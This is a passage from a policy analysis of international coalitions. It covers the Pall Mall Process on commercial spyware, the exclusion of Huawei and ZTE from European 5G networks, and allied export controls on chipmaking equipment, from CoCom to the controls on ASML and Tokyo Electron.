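The code's supporters are a narrower group than the states that launched the process. Nine states listed in the London declaration were not among the code's 25 supporters, including Canada, Australia, Norway, Cyprus, Malaysia and Singapore. The Record's *As spyware market continues to expand, diplomatic Pall Mall Process hits a pivot point* suggests that elections explain the Canadian and Australian absences, but they would not explain the others. That left Japan and South Korea as the Asian supporters.

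The code did, though, reach governments that mattered more than those that signed the American joint statement. Ten of the code's first 25 supporters had not signed the statement by September 2024, including Greece, Hungary, Italy and Ghana, all of which Paulus lists among governments that have abused spyware. The decision to admit buyers therefore worked, but only in gaining signatures, which was always likely because buyers could sign the code without giving up a purchase.

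Several of the most important governments still do not take part in the Pall Mall Process, including Israel and India, where a number of vendors are based, and Spain. Paulus calls Spain's absence "striking" in Panagiotopoulos (2026), *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*. Spain has had a Pegasus scandal and, unlike Israel, has no large spyware export industry to protect. These countries face no penalty for staying out, since supporters have not agreed to deny them anything.

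### The guidelines for companies

The code did not address vendors directly. In November 2025 Britain and France opened a private consultation on good practice for the industry. It drew responses from 68 organisations and individuals, 27 of them from private companies. Panagiotopoulos, who saw a summary of the results, reports that vetting of customers and suppliers was uneven across the market.

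The Washington discussion in January 2026 showed how hard it would be to interest vendors in voluntary rules. One participant had so far heard no reason to sign up. Another pointed out that a vendor might earn more from countries that ignored the rules. Others suggested a reward, such as a single approval that would let a compliant vendor sell to several governments. The foreign official thought governments could shun vendors that refused to sign up and discourage others from buying from them. Either measure would make the coalition something like a club for companies, with access to government buyers as the benefit.

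Governments finalised the guidelines on 11 November 2026. Starks (2026), in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*, describes four parts: complying with regulations and norms, checking customers and business partners, managing risk, and monitoring compliance. Companies should follow export controls, assess risks before selling, build in technical limits on access, and keep watching who can use their products. They should stop sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse, according to Martin (2026), in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*. Companies are asked only to "consider" remedies for victims.

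The guidelines carry no penalties. Any pressure has to come from governments when they buy the tools or license their export, and the guidelines do not commit them to exclude vendors that ignore the advice. Uren (2026), in *Punish the Wicked, Reward the Righteous*, had warned in January that voluntary standards of this kind are "relatively useless without strong government action".

Forty-three countries attended the conference, but only 14 governments endorsed the guidelines, about half as many as supported the state code. The United States, Germany, Italy and Japan were among the 14. American support matters because the United States is a large potential customer and has blacklisted vendors before, but the administration had partly eased its pressure on the industry over the previous year.

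Natalia Krapiva of Access Now told Starks that civil society had wanted more, including mandatory kill switches, greater transparency and stronger checks on customers. A kill switch would let a vendor shut down its product remotely if a customer misused it. Police and intelligence agencies may be reluctant to buy a tool that a foreign company can turn off during an investigation, which would seriously hurt vendors' sales. But vendors already have much of this power, since spyware needs constant updates and soon stops working if the vendor withdraws support.

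The Business and Human Rights Centre, an organisation that tracks corporate abuses, wanted governments to attach binding conditions to their purchases and guarantee that victims would be told, and it was not satisfied with the final guidelines. Pytlak was more positive, telling Starks that negotiations had moved the text from a heavy emphasis on national security toward a better balance with human rights.

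### Italy and Paragon

Italy took part in the London conference, backed the state code and endorsed the industry guidelines. Outsiders have been able to examine its conduct more closely than that of any other supporter, because investigators found spyware on the phones of people in Italy while the process was under way.

In early 2025, WhatsApp warned a journalist and members of an Italian group that helps migrants, among other users, that their phones had been targeted with Paragon's Graphite spyware. According to Freedom House's *How the Pall Mall Process Can Help Combat Commercial Spyware Abuse*, reports followed that an Italian official had admitted that the intelligence services authorised its use against some of them.

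In March 2025 Citizen Lab reported forensic traces of Graphite on the Android phones of Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia, founders of the rescue organisation Mediterranea Saving Humans. It found none on the phone of Francesco Cancellato, editor of the news site Fanpage, whom WhatsApp had also warned. This did not rule out an infection, because Android's records are patchy and later activity can overwrite them. In June Citizen Lab confirmed with high confidence that someone had used Graphite against the iPhones of Ciro Pellegrino, another Fanpage journalist, and a second European journalist who asked not to be named. Evidence from both attacks pointed to the same Paragon customer, which Citizen Lab did not identify.

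COPASIR, the Italian parliament's committee on the intelligence services, reported on its inquiry in early June 2025. It found that the services had used Graphite on the activists Casarini and Caccia with legal authorisation, and that their interest was in irregular migration, not the men's activism. It found no evidence that the services had spied on the journalist Cancellato. Citizen Lab published its findings on Pellegrino about a week later. The inquiry did not establish who had spied on either journalist.

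Italian agencies did lose access to Graphite. Paragon says it offered the government a way to check whether anyone had used the system against Cancellato, and ended the contracts when the government declined. Italian officials said the contracts ended by mutual agreement and that the proposed check would have compromised national security. On either account, the change followed WhatsApp's disclosure and a commercial dispute. The Pall Mall Process, which Italy had joined a year earlier, played no visible part.

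In June 2025 a group of civil society organisations called on the European Commission to formally join the Pall Mall Process and turn member states' separate pledges into a common European response (ARTICLE 19, *Letter to EU Institutions on the Paragon Case*, 2025). The organisations evidently did not expect the pledges to be enough on their own.

The Italian case also exposes a problem with the code itself, because nobody outside Italy has authority to decide whether spying on the two activists broke it. The government could answer a critic by saying that the purpose was lawful, that the services had authorisation, and that a parliamentary committee reviewed the operation afterwards, all of which the code recommends. The critic could reply that hacking people who rescue migrants at sea is neither necessary nor proportionate, but under the code each state tests its operations against "nationally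 determined principles".

### Greece, Poland and Hungary

Greece, Poland and Hungary all support the code, and their responses to their own scandals have little else in common.

In Greece, the head of the intelligence service and the prime minister's chief aide resigned in August 2022 amid revelations about the surveillance of politicians and journalists. That December, parliament made it a crime to sell or use spyware privately but allowed state agencies to acquire it under conditions the government would set. In February 2026, in the Predator spyware case, a court convicted people from the companies involved but no officials.

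Poland has gone furthest in investigating its past use of spyware. Its new government disclosed that the previous one had targeted almost 600 people with Pegasus, parliament opened an inquiry, and prosecutors have now brought charges. In Hungary, by contrast, a senior ruling-party politician acknowledged in 2021 that the interior ministry had bought Pegasus, and the data protection authority concluded in early 2022 that its use had been lawful.

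Most of these decisions came before the code, and Poland's followed its change of government. Hungary had stayed out of the London declaration but endorsed the code in 2025 without first revisiting that conclusion. A state's signature is therefore very weak evidence of how it treats victims at home.

### Does the process normalise spyware?

Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a law professor and former UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, thinks the process does harm. Ní Aoláin made this case in a paper launched in Brussels in June 2026, an event described in the University of Minnesota Law School's *The Human Rights Center and European Digital Rights Held a Brussels Press Conference* (2026). Ní Aoláin told Panagiotopoulos that governments used to deny using commercial spyware, and that the process moves them to "an embrace of use" and "encourages, recognizes, and anticipates" more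 of it. On this view, rules for responsible use give governments a respectable way to describe purchases that once embarrassed them, but leave their obligations under human rights law vague.

Alexandra Paulus, the German researcher who analysed the code in 2025, shares some of these worries. The code treats a use as irresponsible if it threatens human rights, lacks safeguards, or breaks international law, "with due regard to domestic law". Paulus notes that it gives no guidance on practices that are legal at home but violate rights abroad. Paulus also sees a risk that endorsing responsible buyers will increase demand and enlarge the market. A change of government can also leave the tools with a less careful successor.

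But Paulus values the process for being modest. Paulus told Panagiotopoulos that earlier diplomatic efforts on cybersecurity gathered many states and achieved little, whereas this one brings together a small like-minded group on a narrow problem. Drafting the state code started debates inside governments "that had not taken place before". This is plausible, because to answer the organisers' survey, foreign ministries had to ask police, defence and intelligence officials what they bought and under what rules, and some had apparently never asked.

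This is the most specific benefit anyone has claimed for the process, and it would count as an effect because those conversations had no other obvious cause. But the claim rests on the word of a well-informed participant, and Paulus does not name a government that went on to change a law or cancel a purchase. Members of the Freedom Online Coalition similarly claimed that membership helped them argue their case at home, but this led to little visible change in national practice.

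Ní Aoláin's charge is also hard to prove. Dozens of countries had bought spyware before the first meeting in London, and Greece wrote state purchases into law more than a year before it, so the process cannot have started the trend toward open use. It is unknown whether the process is speeding up that trend. The better evidence for the charge concerns companies. In January 2026 NSO Group issued a "transparency report" that advertised its participation in the process, which led campaigners to warn of whitewashing, according to The Record's *Spyware maker is hijacking diplomatic efforts to limit commercial hacking*. After NSO had gained this publicity, diplomats told Panagiotopoulos that the process would not consult companies under sanctions or facing legal proceedings in participating states.

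Both critics think the code needs a way to hold governments to it. Paulus doubts it will get one, because governments with weaker intelligence services see the hacking tools they buy as vital to their security and are unlikely to accept such a mechanism voluntarily.

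## Excluding Huawei and ZTE from 5G networks

Keeping Chinese suppliers out of 5G networks was more expensive than signing the Pall Mall code, which governments could do without giving up any purchases. Phone companies had to forgo competitively priced equipment and sometimes remove what they had already installed. Huawei was the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment, and its smaller Chinese rival ZTE was also among the leaders.

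The company that supplies a mobile network sends it software updates for years and often has remote access for maintenance. A hostile state that controlled the supplier could copy the traffic or shut the network down in a crisis. A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. In older networks, a government could keep a risky supplier out of the central core, which handles the most sensitive functions, and still let it provide the antennas. In 5G, operators can move some core functions closer to the antennas, which makes this separation harder. In October 2019 the EU published a risk assessment that warned about suppliers from countries without "legislative or democratic checks and balances" but did not name China, as ChinaFile's *The Future of Huawei in Europe* (2019) points out.

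### Prague, the Clean Network and the EU toolbox

Officials from more than 30 countries met in Prague in May 2019 to discuss 5G security. The organisers did not invite China or Russia, according to CircleID's *Countries Hold Meeting on 5G Security and Policy in Prague* (2019). The Czech chairman closed the meeting with the Prague 5G Security Conference's *The Prague Proposals* (2019), a statement that governments did not have to sign. It recommended that they consider the risk of a foreign state influencing a supplier. The text was not binding and named no supplier, according to Reuters' *Western allies agree 5G security guidelines, warn of outside influence* (2019).

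The American Clean Network was much blunter. The US State Department named the Chinese Communist Party as the threat in *Announcing the Expansion of the Clean Network to Safeguard America’s Assets* (2020). In April 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced that 5G traffic to and from American diplomatic posts would have to avoid untrusted suppliers. That August he added programmes for phone carriers, app stores, apps, cloud services and undersea cables. Other governments were to become "clean countries" that allow only "trusted" vendors in their 5G networks, according to CCAS's *China-US*, a summary by an Indian research centre.

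Only the rules for America's own facilities were binding. By the end of 2020 Washington counted more than 50 countries as "clean", including nearly all EU members, although many of their networks still used Chinese equipment. Brazil endorsed the programme's principles in November 2020, but the rules of its 5G auction a year later let phone companies keep using Huawei. In January 2021 the US development finance agency agreed to help Ecuador refinance its debts to China in a deal tied to joining the Clean Network. This came closer to a club than anything in Prague, but such bargains were rare, and the Biden administration dropped the programme's name.

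The EU's 5G security toolbox, published on 29 January 2020, was the most specific of the three. Under the main measures listed in ENISA's *Report on the EU 5G Toolbox Implementation by Member States Published*, governments agreed to assess each supplier's risk, restrict high-risk suppliers, exclude them where necessary from critical parts of the network, such as the core, and make sure that operators did not depend on a single vendor. The toolbox did not name Huawei or ZTE either. EU treaties leave national security to member states, so the European Commission could ask for progress reports but could not order a government to act.

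### What EU governments did with the same advice

All EU members received the toolbox on the same day, so the differences in what they did next must have other causes. Comparing them does not show the toolbox's average effect, because no member went without it.

By June 2023, 24 of the 27 EU members had passed or were drafting laws that let them assess and restrict suppliers, according to the European Commission's *Commission announces next steps on cybersecurity of 5G networks*. Only ten had imposed restrictions, and three more were working on doing so. The Commission also said that Huawei and ZTE posed materially higher risks than other suppliers, and that the governments that had restricted them were justified.

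That is still the most recent full count. BISI's *EU's Evolving Governance of High-Risk Telecom Technology* concludes from the Commission's later statements that only a limited number of countries have acted.

Some of the ten were already tightening their rules before the toolbox appeared. France passed a law in August 2019 that requires operators to get permission for sensitive 5G equipment, and a Swedish law on the security of radio networks took effect four weeks before the toolbox was published. Both governments had taken part in the EU's joint work on 5G during 2019, which may have influenced them, but their compliance looks mostly like a selection effect. The toolbox is more likely to have changed policy in Portugal. The country had welcomed Chinese investment, and a Chinese state company was the largest shareholder in its main electricity company. In May 2023 its cybersecurity council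 nevertheless moved against 5G suppliers from outside the EU, NATO and the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

Countries outside the EU varied similarly. Telenor, Norway's largest operator, chose the Swedish company Ericsson for its 5G network in December 2019, without a government ban. In Switzerland, Sunrise built its 5G network with Huawei. These two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that local conditions mattered more than whether a government had received the toolbox.

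### Why the responses differed

Excluding Chinese vendors was difficult in large part because of the equipment operators had already installed. New 5G antennas usually have to work with the 4G equipment already on the mast, and operators generally find it easiest to buy both from the same company. An operator that had built its 4G network with Huawei therefore had to replace older equipment too if it wanted 5G from another vendor. The Danish consultancy Strand Consult, which favours excluding Chinese vendors, estimated in 2022 that Huawei supplied 59% of Germany's 5G radio equipment and that Chinese vendors supplied all of Cyprus's.

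Estimates of the cost of excluding Chinese vendors varied widely. In 2019 the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, estimated that a ban would add €55 billion to the cost of building 5G in Europe. Strand Consult put the cost of replacing the Chinese equipment at about $3.5 billion. The GSMA included the higher prices that operators would pay for years with fewer suppliers, while Strand Consult left out equipment that operators would soon have replaced anyway. Operators had an interest in the higher estimate, and governments reluctant to act could cite it.

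Trade with China also mattered. In December 2019 China's ambassador in Berlin warned that excluding Huawei would have consequences, and mentioned German cars. Volkswagen, BMW and Mercedes all depended heavily on Chinese buyers. A smaller exporter had less to lose, though Sweden's decision did hurt its trade with China.

Governments that relied most on American protection were quicker to make commitments on 5G security. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania all signed declarations with the United States in 2019 or 2020. Romania had a law implementing its declaration by 2021, but Poland still had none at the end of 2025, more than six years after signing. Polish operators used a lot of Huawei equipment, which suggests that installed equipment can outweigh even a strong wish to please an ally.

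### Sweden, Britain and Germany

Three governments ended up restricting Chinese suppliers on very different terms.

| Country | Decision | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 14 July 2020 | No new Huawei purchases for 5G after the end of 2020; Huawei out of 5G networks by the end of 2027 |
| Sweden | 20 October 2020 | No Huawei or ZTE in new equipment on the main 5G frequencies; existing equipment out by 1 January 2025 |
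| Germany | 11 July 2024 | Huawei and ZTE out of the 5G core by the end of 2026 and out of key management software by the end of 2029; antennas may stay |

Sweden's telecoms regulator consulted the armed forces and the security service, then excluded Huawei and ZTE in the conditions for its auction of 5G frequencies. The timing was good because operators knew the rule before they bid and before they had built much 5G. A lawsuit by Huawei delayed the auction until January 2021, but Swedish courts upheld the decision that June and again in 2022.

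Sweden joined NATO only in 2024, so alliance obligations do not explain its ban on Huawei and ZTE. Swedish operators had an obvious domestic alternative in Ericsson, but Ericsson's chief executive lobbied against the ban, fearing for the company's business in China. In 2021 Ericsson won about 2% of a large 5G contract from China Mobile, a state-owned operator, down from 11% the year before.

Germany had auctioned its main 5G frequencies by June 2019, seven months before the toolbox, so it could no longer do what Sweden did. Angela Merkel's government resisted naming Huawei. A law of May 2021 let the interior ministry prohibit critical components from untrustworthy manufacturers, but only in consultation with other ministries. Operators kept installing Huawei antennas. The interior ministry began a review of Chinese components in 2023, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made German politicians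 more wary of depending on an autocracy.

In July 2024 Germany signed contracts with its three established operators, Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica. The operators had to remove Chinese components from the core, where they had relatively few, but could keep their many Chinese antennas, which would have cost the most to replace. The contracts count as compliance with the toolbox, which singles out the core, but they came four and a half years after it. In November 2025 Chancellor Friedrich Merz said Germany would allow no Huawei components in its 6G network. Commercial 6G networks do not exist yet, so operators have nothing to remove, and a ban could work as Sweden's did if the government writes it into the rules before they start to build.

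### The American chip rules and the British reversal

Britain offers the best evidence of what changed a government's mind, because it decided the same question twice in less than six months. On 28 January 2020, the day before the EU published its toolbox, the British government barred high-risk vendors from the core of its 5G networks and capped their share of the rest at 35%. It had contributed to the EU risk assessment as a member state, and American officials had lobbied it for months, but this advice and persuasion had led only to restrictions, not a full ban.

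On 15 May 2020 the US Commerce Department began requiring chipmakers anywhere in the world to get an American licence before using American technology to make chips to Huawei's designs. Nearly all chipmakers used such technology. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that Huawei would have to switch to chips that British engineers could not vouch for. The British government gave this as its reason when it announced its ban on Huawei 5G equipment on 14 July. The Commerce Department tightened its rules further in August.

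In March, 38 Conservative members of parliament also rebelled against the January decision, and relations with Beijing worsened that spring over the pandemic and a new security law for Hong Kong. Ministers who wanted to change course for political reasons would have welcomed a technical justification. The rebels might have forced a ban eventually, but the chip rules best explain why it came in July.

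The rules affected every country that bought from Huawei, but Germany did not follow Britain. They seem to have swayed the British government, which was already divided, and to have had much less effect on the German government, which wanted to keep buying. A single state, not a coalition, imposed the rules.

### Market shares and replacement costs

Huawei lost market share in many of the countries that restricted it, but not worldwide. The research firm Dell'Oro put its share of global telecoms equipment revenue at about 28% in 2019 and 31% in 2024, more than twice that of Ericsson or Nokia. Sales in China made up for its losses abroad. China built more 5G base stations than the rest of the world combined and gave most of the work to Huawei and ZTE.

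European networks have moved away from Chinese vendors, but unevenly. Strand Consult found that Chinese vendors supplied more than half of the 4G radio equipment in 16 of 31 European countries, but more than half of the 5G equipment in only eight. Some operators, such as Telenor, switched suppliers before any government told them to, perhaps because they expected a ban. The coalition may have contributed to that expectation, but Washington's campaign and doubts about Huawei's chip supply probably contributed more.

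The chip rules hurt Huawei's phone business much more than its network business. The company's total revenue fell by 29% in 2021, while its revenue from telecoms operators fell by about 7%. Huawei had stockpiled chips, and it needs far fewer of them for base stations than for phones.

Operators' costs have been lower than the GSMA's forecast suggested, at least where governments gave them time. BT, Britain's largest operator, estimated in January 2020 that the 35% cap would cost it £500 million over five years. In July it said it could meet the full ban within that amount because it had until 2027 to replace equipment. The British government expected the cap and the ban together to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

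The United States pays its small rural carriers to remove Chinese equipment. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion, but the carriers needed about $5 billion, and Congress did not approve the rest until December 2024. France refused to compensate its operators, and its Constitutional Council rejected the operators' challenge.

### The proposal to make exclusion binding

By late 2025 the Commission was looking for ways to turn its voluntary 2020 recommendation into a legal requirement, according to The Straits Times' *EU explores Huawei ban in mobile networks of member countries* (2025). On 20 January 2026 it proposed a new Cybersecurity Act. The Commission had complained about uneven use of the toolbox, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 European Commission proposes mandatory phase out* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told the European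 Parliament that the EU needed "to finalise what many member states have done".

The draft would let the Commission designate countries as cybersecurity risks and then list suppliers tied to them. Mobile operators would have up to 36 months after the list appeared to remove those suppliers' components from key parts of their networks. Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to restrict high risk ICT suppliers* (2026) adds that the removal requirement would cover fixed and satellite networks, with no deadline yet. It also notes that the Commission could update the list of key parts, so the rules might extend to 6G. As an EU regulation, the act would apply directly in every member state.

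In May 2026, while lawmakers debated the draft, the Commission recommended that governments exclude Huawei and ZTE from operators' connectivity infrastructure, days after China had threatened countermeasures over the draft (Landauro, 2026, *EU recommends member states to not use Huwaei, ZTE in connectivity infrastructure*).

Member states have since weakened the draft. Some questioned the EU's power to legislate on what they regard as national security, according to Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States' Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026). A case before the EU's Court of Justice bears on the same question. The mobile operator Elisa brought it after Estonia refused to let it use Huawei equipment. In September governments proposed a more flexible deadline based on the level of risk, the state of the network and the alternatives available (Telecompaper's *EU states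 call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*). Spain wanted four years and the European Parliament wanted two (El Español's *El Parlamento Europeo reduce a dos años el plazo*, 2026).

At the end of November 2026, EU governments dropped the power to designate countries, reportedly because they feared Chinese retaliation. They kept the power to ban or remove equipment from individual companies (Kitson, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*, 2026), so Huawei remains exposed (Le Monde Informatique, *Cybersecurity Act : l’UE renoncerait à classer la Chine*, 2026). In early December the act was still not law.

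With this proposal, the European Commission conceded that advice was not enough, after promoting the toolbox for six years. The toolbox had worked for governments that already wanted to act or could do so cheaply, and it gave the others model measures, which the draft act builds on. It did little to persuade governments with a lot of Chinese equipment in their networks and a lot of trade to lose. A binding law would change that because EU members can outvote a reluctant government, which was not possible in the Prague meeting or the Clean Network. But the same governments vote on the law, and fear of China has shaped their amendments much as it shaped their use of the toolbox.

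A senior Commission official has defended the 36-month deadline by saying that several EU countries had already completed their phaseouts faster (Tar and Swift, 2026, *EU 5G vendor phaseout timeline factors in member states' experience, official says*). Even if so, those countries chose to go first, probably because they had less to replace, so their experience is a poor guide to how long Germany or Spain would need.

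### Objections to the exclusions

China calls the exclusions protectionism. At the World Trade Organization in June 2026, it asked the EU to delete or substantially rewrite the provisions on risky countries and suppliers, as Global Times' *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026) reported. The charge has some basis. The main beneficiaries, Ericsson and Nokia, are European, and *EU Cybersecurity Act 2.0 proposal*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes the draft as an example of the growing use of sector-specific trade barriers. But protectionism is a poor explanation of the motives for the bans, because Britain and Australia banned Huawei without a large manufacturer of their own to protect, and Ericsson opposed the ban in its home country.

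The chief executives of 17 European operators have also objected, warning in a letter that compulsory removal could use up money they need for 5G and 6G, according to *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026). The newspaper is a Chinese state outlet with its own reasons to publicise the letter.

A harder objection to answer is that nobody has publicly shown that Huawei put a backdoor in a 5G network for the Chinese state. British engineers examined Huawei's products for years in a dedicated centre that the company paid for. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious defects in Huawei's software, but the National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. In 2021 a Dutch newspaper reported that a confidential 2010 study for the operator KPN had concluded that Huawei staff could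 have listened to calls on its network. KPN said it had no evidence that they had done so.

Supporters of exclusion reply that a government should not wait for proof, because a supplier with a clean record can still send a harmful update, and the network may take years to replace. The reasoning is sound, but it depends on a judgement about the Chinese state rather than on proven misconduct by Huawei. Governments that trust Beijing more, or need cheap networks more, have little reason to share that judgement.

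Most governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America have not shared the coalition's position on Huawei and ZTE. By a common estimate, Huawei built about 70% of Africa's 4G networks, often with loans from Chinese state banks, and the United States and Europe seldom offered comparable finance. Thailand and the Philippines both have 5G networks with Huawei equipment. India is the main exception. It left Huawei and ZTE out of its 5G trials in May 2021, less than a year after Chinese troops killed 20 Indian soldiers in a border clash, and the clash explains that decision better than the 5G security principles officials agreed in Prague.

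## Export controls on chipmaking equipment, from CoCom to Pax Silica

The American chip rules of 2020 targeted a single company, Huawei. In October 2022 the United States tried to stop China from making advanced chips. For that it needed help from the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies sell machines that American firms do not make. Western governments had tried similar controls during the Cold War through CoCom, the committee that came before the Wassenaar Arrangement.

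### CoCom, 1949–1994

The United States and six West European governments set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, at the end of 1949. It met in Paris and eventually had 17 members, which were Japan, Australia and every NATO state except Iceland. The members signed no treaty but agreed on three control lists, covering arms, nuclear materials and dual-use goods. A government that wanted to sell a listed item to a communist country had to ask the committee for an exception, which any other member could block. CoCom had no inspectors, so it relied on each government to police its own exporters.

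A 1951 American law let the United States end aid to any country that shipped listed goods to the Soviet bloc. The Swedish economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson argued in 1968 that Washington had used this threat to force the embargo on reluctant allies. Later historians working from government archives found more bargaining than coercion. No president ever ended an ally's aid under the law, and the allies often got their way. They cut the lists sharply in 1954. In 1957, over American objections, Britain dropped the stricter controls that CoCom members had applied to China since the Korean War, and most other members followed.

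American commitment varied too. During the détente of the 1970s, the United States asked for more exceptions than any other member. Michael Mastanduno concluded in *Economic Containment* (1992) that CoCom depended on American leadership, which included holding American exporters to the standards Washington demanded of others.

In the best-known breach of CoCom controls, Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company, shipped four computer-controlled milling machines to a Leningrad shipyard in the early 1980s. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state arms maker, supplied the controllers. The machines could cut large propellers very precisely, and smoother blades make a submarine quieter. Toshiba Machine had told Japanese officials that it was exporting a simpler model. Nobody at CoCom noticed until an employee of the trading company that handled the deal wrote to the committee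 in late 1985, and governments did little until American officials pressed them in 1987.

A Tokyo court gave two managers suspended sentences and fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, less than $20,000, for a deal worth about $17 million. The US Congress was much harsher, banning imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years and barring the Toshiba parent company from US government contracts. Japan then raised its penalties and hired more licensing staff, more because of the threat to its exports to America than because of anything CoCom did.

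It is uncertain how much damage the sale did. Soviet submarines had begun getting quieter before the machines arrived, and a Norwegian police investigation found that companies in several other CoCom countries had sold the Soviet Union comparable machines since the 1970s.

Most historians think CoCom delayed Soviet access to Western technology and made it more expensive, but did not prevent it. Adler-Karlsson found very little effect on Soviet growth or military strength. Chips are probably the best evidence that the controls worked. The Soviet Union stole designs and smuggled in equipment on a large scale, yet its chip industry stayed years behind, partly because a copied chip was out of date by the time a factory could produce it. But Soviet planning gave factories little reason to adopt new methods, even ones the state had bought legally, so the controls mostly added to an existing weakness.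 A US National Academies panel also estimated in 1987 that export controls had cost the American economy about $9.3 billion in a single year.

### Why chipmaking equipment is a chokepoint

A chip factory builds circuits on a silicon wafer layer by layer. For each layer, machines deposit a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it, etch away the unwanted material and measure the result. American, Japanese and Dutch companies make about 90% of this equipment by value. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, all American, are strong in deposition, etching and inspection. Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that coat wafers for the most advanced chips.

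Lithography machines, which project the pattern, are the hardest to replace. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which a machine produces by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. Its Japanese rivals Nikon and Canon never brought one to market. ASML depends on mirrors from the German company Zeiss, and it gets its light sources from its own plant in San Diego, which gives the United States some legal authority over its products.

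ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. The Wassenaar list already covered EUV, so ASML needed a Dutch licence to fill a Chinese order, and from 2019, after American lobbying, the Dutch government withheld it. The list did not cover the previous generation, called immersion machines, which project a longer wavelength of light through water. A chipmaker can make fairly advanced chips with these by exposing each layer of the chip several times, although this is slower and spoils more chips. Much of the diplomacy since 2022 has been about immersion machines.

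### From American rules to allied rules

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for equipment going to Chinese factories that make advanced chips, and said it would refuse most applications. The threshold for processors was the generation the industry calls 14 or 16 nanometres. The department also barred American citizens and residents from supporting such factories. The United States acted alone, and its equipment makers complained that ASML and Tokyo Electron would take their customers.

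American officials spent the next three months persuading the Dutch and Japanese governments. In late January 2023 the three reached an understanding, but they published no text. The main controls that followed are these:

| Date | Government | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Japan | Licences for 23 types of equipment, for all but 42 countries |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Licences for ASML's more advanced immersion machines |
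| October 2023 | United States | Licences for two older ASML immersion models if they are going to advanced Chinese factories |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Takes over licensing of those two models |
| December 2024 | United States | 140 more companies blacklisted; controls on 24 further types of equipment and on the fast memory that AI chips need |
| April 2025 | Netherlands | Licences for more measuring and inspection equipment |

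The United States could control exports of a Dutch machine in October 2023 because American law covers some goods made abroad. One rule applies to foreign products that contain more than a set share of American parts, and the Commerce Department reduced that share to zero for these lithography machines. Another, the foreign direct product rule, covers goods made with American technology even if they contain no American parts. The department had used this rule against Huawei, and in December 2024 it extended the rule to chipmaking equipment but exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. A government whose own export controls satisfy the United States can therefore make its licensing decisions without American officials.

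There is little sign of a selection effect here. Neither the Netherlands nor Japan is known to have planned such controls before the United States asked for them. Both had a large exporter that stood to lose sales, and both changed binding law within eight months of the understanding. By the measure Downs and colleagues use, this is much deeper cooperation than the Pall Mall code or the Prague proposals.

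But the change came more from American pressure than from shared commitment. In 2024 American officials reportedly told allies that they might apply the foreign direct product rule to ASML and Tokyo Electron if the companies kept supplying China with advanced technology. That September, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said it was becoming harder to argue that the restrictions were about national security. The Dutch and Japanese governments also resisted American requests to stop their companies from servicing machines already installed in China.

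### Parallel controls outside Wassenaar

Russia's veto blocked Wassenaar controls on this equipment, as it did for quantum computers and the newest chip designs. Spain instead wrote controls on those into its own laws in 2023, and Britain, France and Canada did the same in 2024.

When the United States issued its version in September 2024, it added an exception that lets American companies ship the listed items without a licence to countries that have adopted equivalent controls. This makes the arrangement a little like a club, but the benefit is small, since the United States would normally license exports to a close ally anyway and the exception saves only the wait. The arrangement also has no secretariat and no agreed text.

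### What China bought before the rules took effect

The Dutch government announced its controls in March 2023 but did not apply them until September, and it then let ASML fill some existing orders until the end of the year. Japan gave almost four months' notice. Chinese chipmakers used the time to import nearly $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, about 70% more than in the same months of 2022. In November, the value of China's lithography imports from the Netherlands was around ten times that of a year earlier.

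The companies' accounts show the same surge. Tokyo Electron's financial year runs from April to March, so its figures start three months later than ASML's.

| Year | ASML's sales to China | China's share of ASML's sales | China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | €2.7 billion | 15% | 28% |
| 2022 | €2.9 billion | 14% | 24% |
| 2023 | €7.3 billion | 26% | 44% |
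| 2024 | €10.2 billion | 36% | 42% |

Stockpiling explains only part of this. ASML had a backlog of Chinese orders from the chip shortage, and it could fill them in 2023 because customers elsewhere were postponing theirs. Most of the machines were older models for making ordinary chips, and no rule covered them. SEMI, the industry's trade association, put China's spending on chip equipment at about $28 billion in 2022 and nearly $50 billion in 2024, more than 40% of the world total.

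China bought more foreign chipmaking equipment during the first two years of allied controls than ever before. Sales have since fallen. China accounted for about a third of ASML's machine sales in 2025, and in January 2026 ASML expected China to provide around 20% of its revenue that year. Chinese factories already had a lot of machines, which may explain the drop just as well as the controls do.

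### The case that the controls slowed China

The evidence on the controls' effect comes mainly from SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. In July 2022, before the American rules, the research firm TechInsights found that SMIC was making chips comparable to the 7-nanometre generation that TSMC, the Taiwanese market leader, had put into mass production in 2018. In September 2023 TechInsights found an improved version in a Huawei phone. Many commentators took this as proof that the controls had failed, but SMIC's progress then slowed. In late 2025 TechInsights found that a chip in another Huawei phone used a better process, which still fell short of the 5-nanometre generation that TSMC had been producing since 2020. SMIC's lag behind TSMC had grown from three or four years to more than five.

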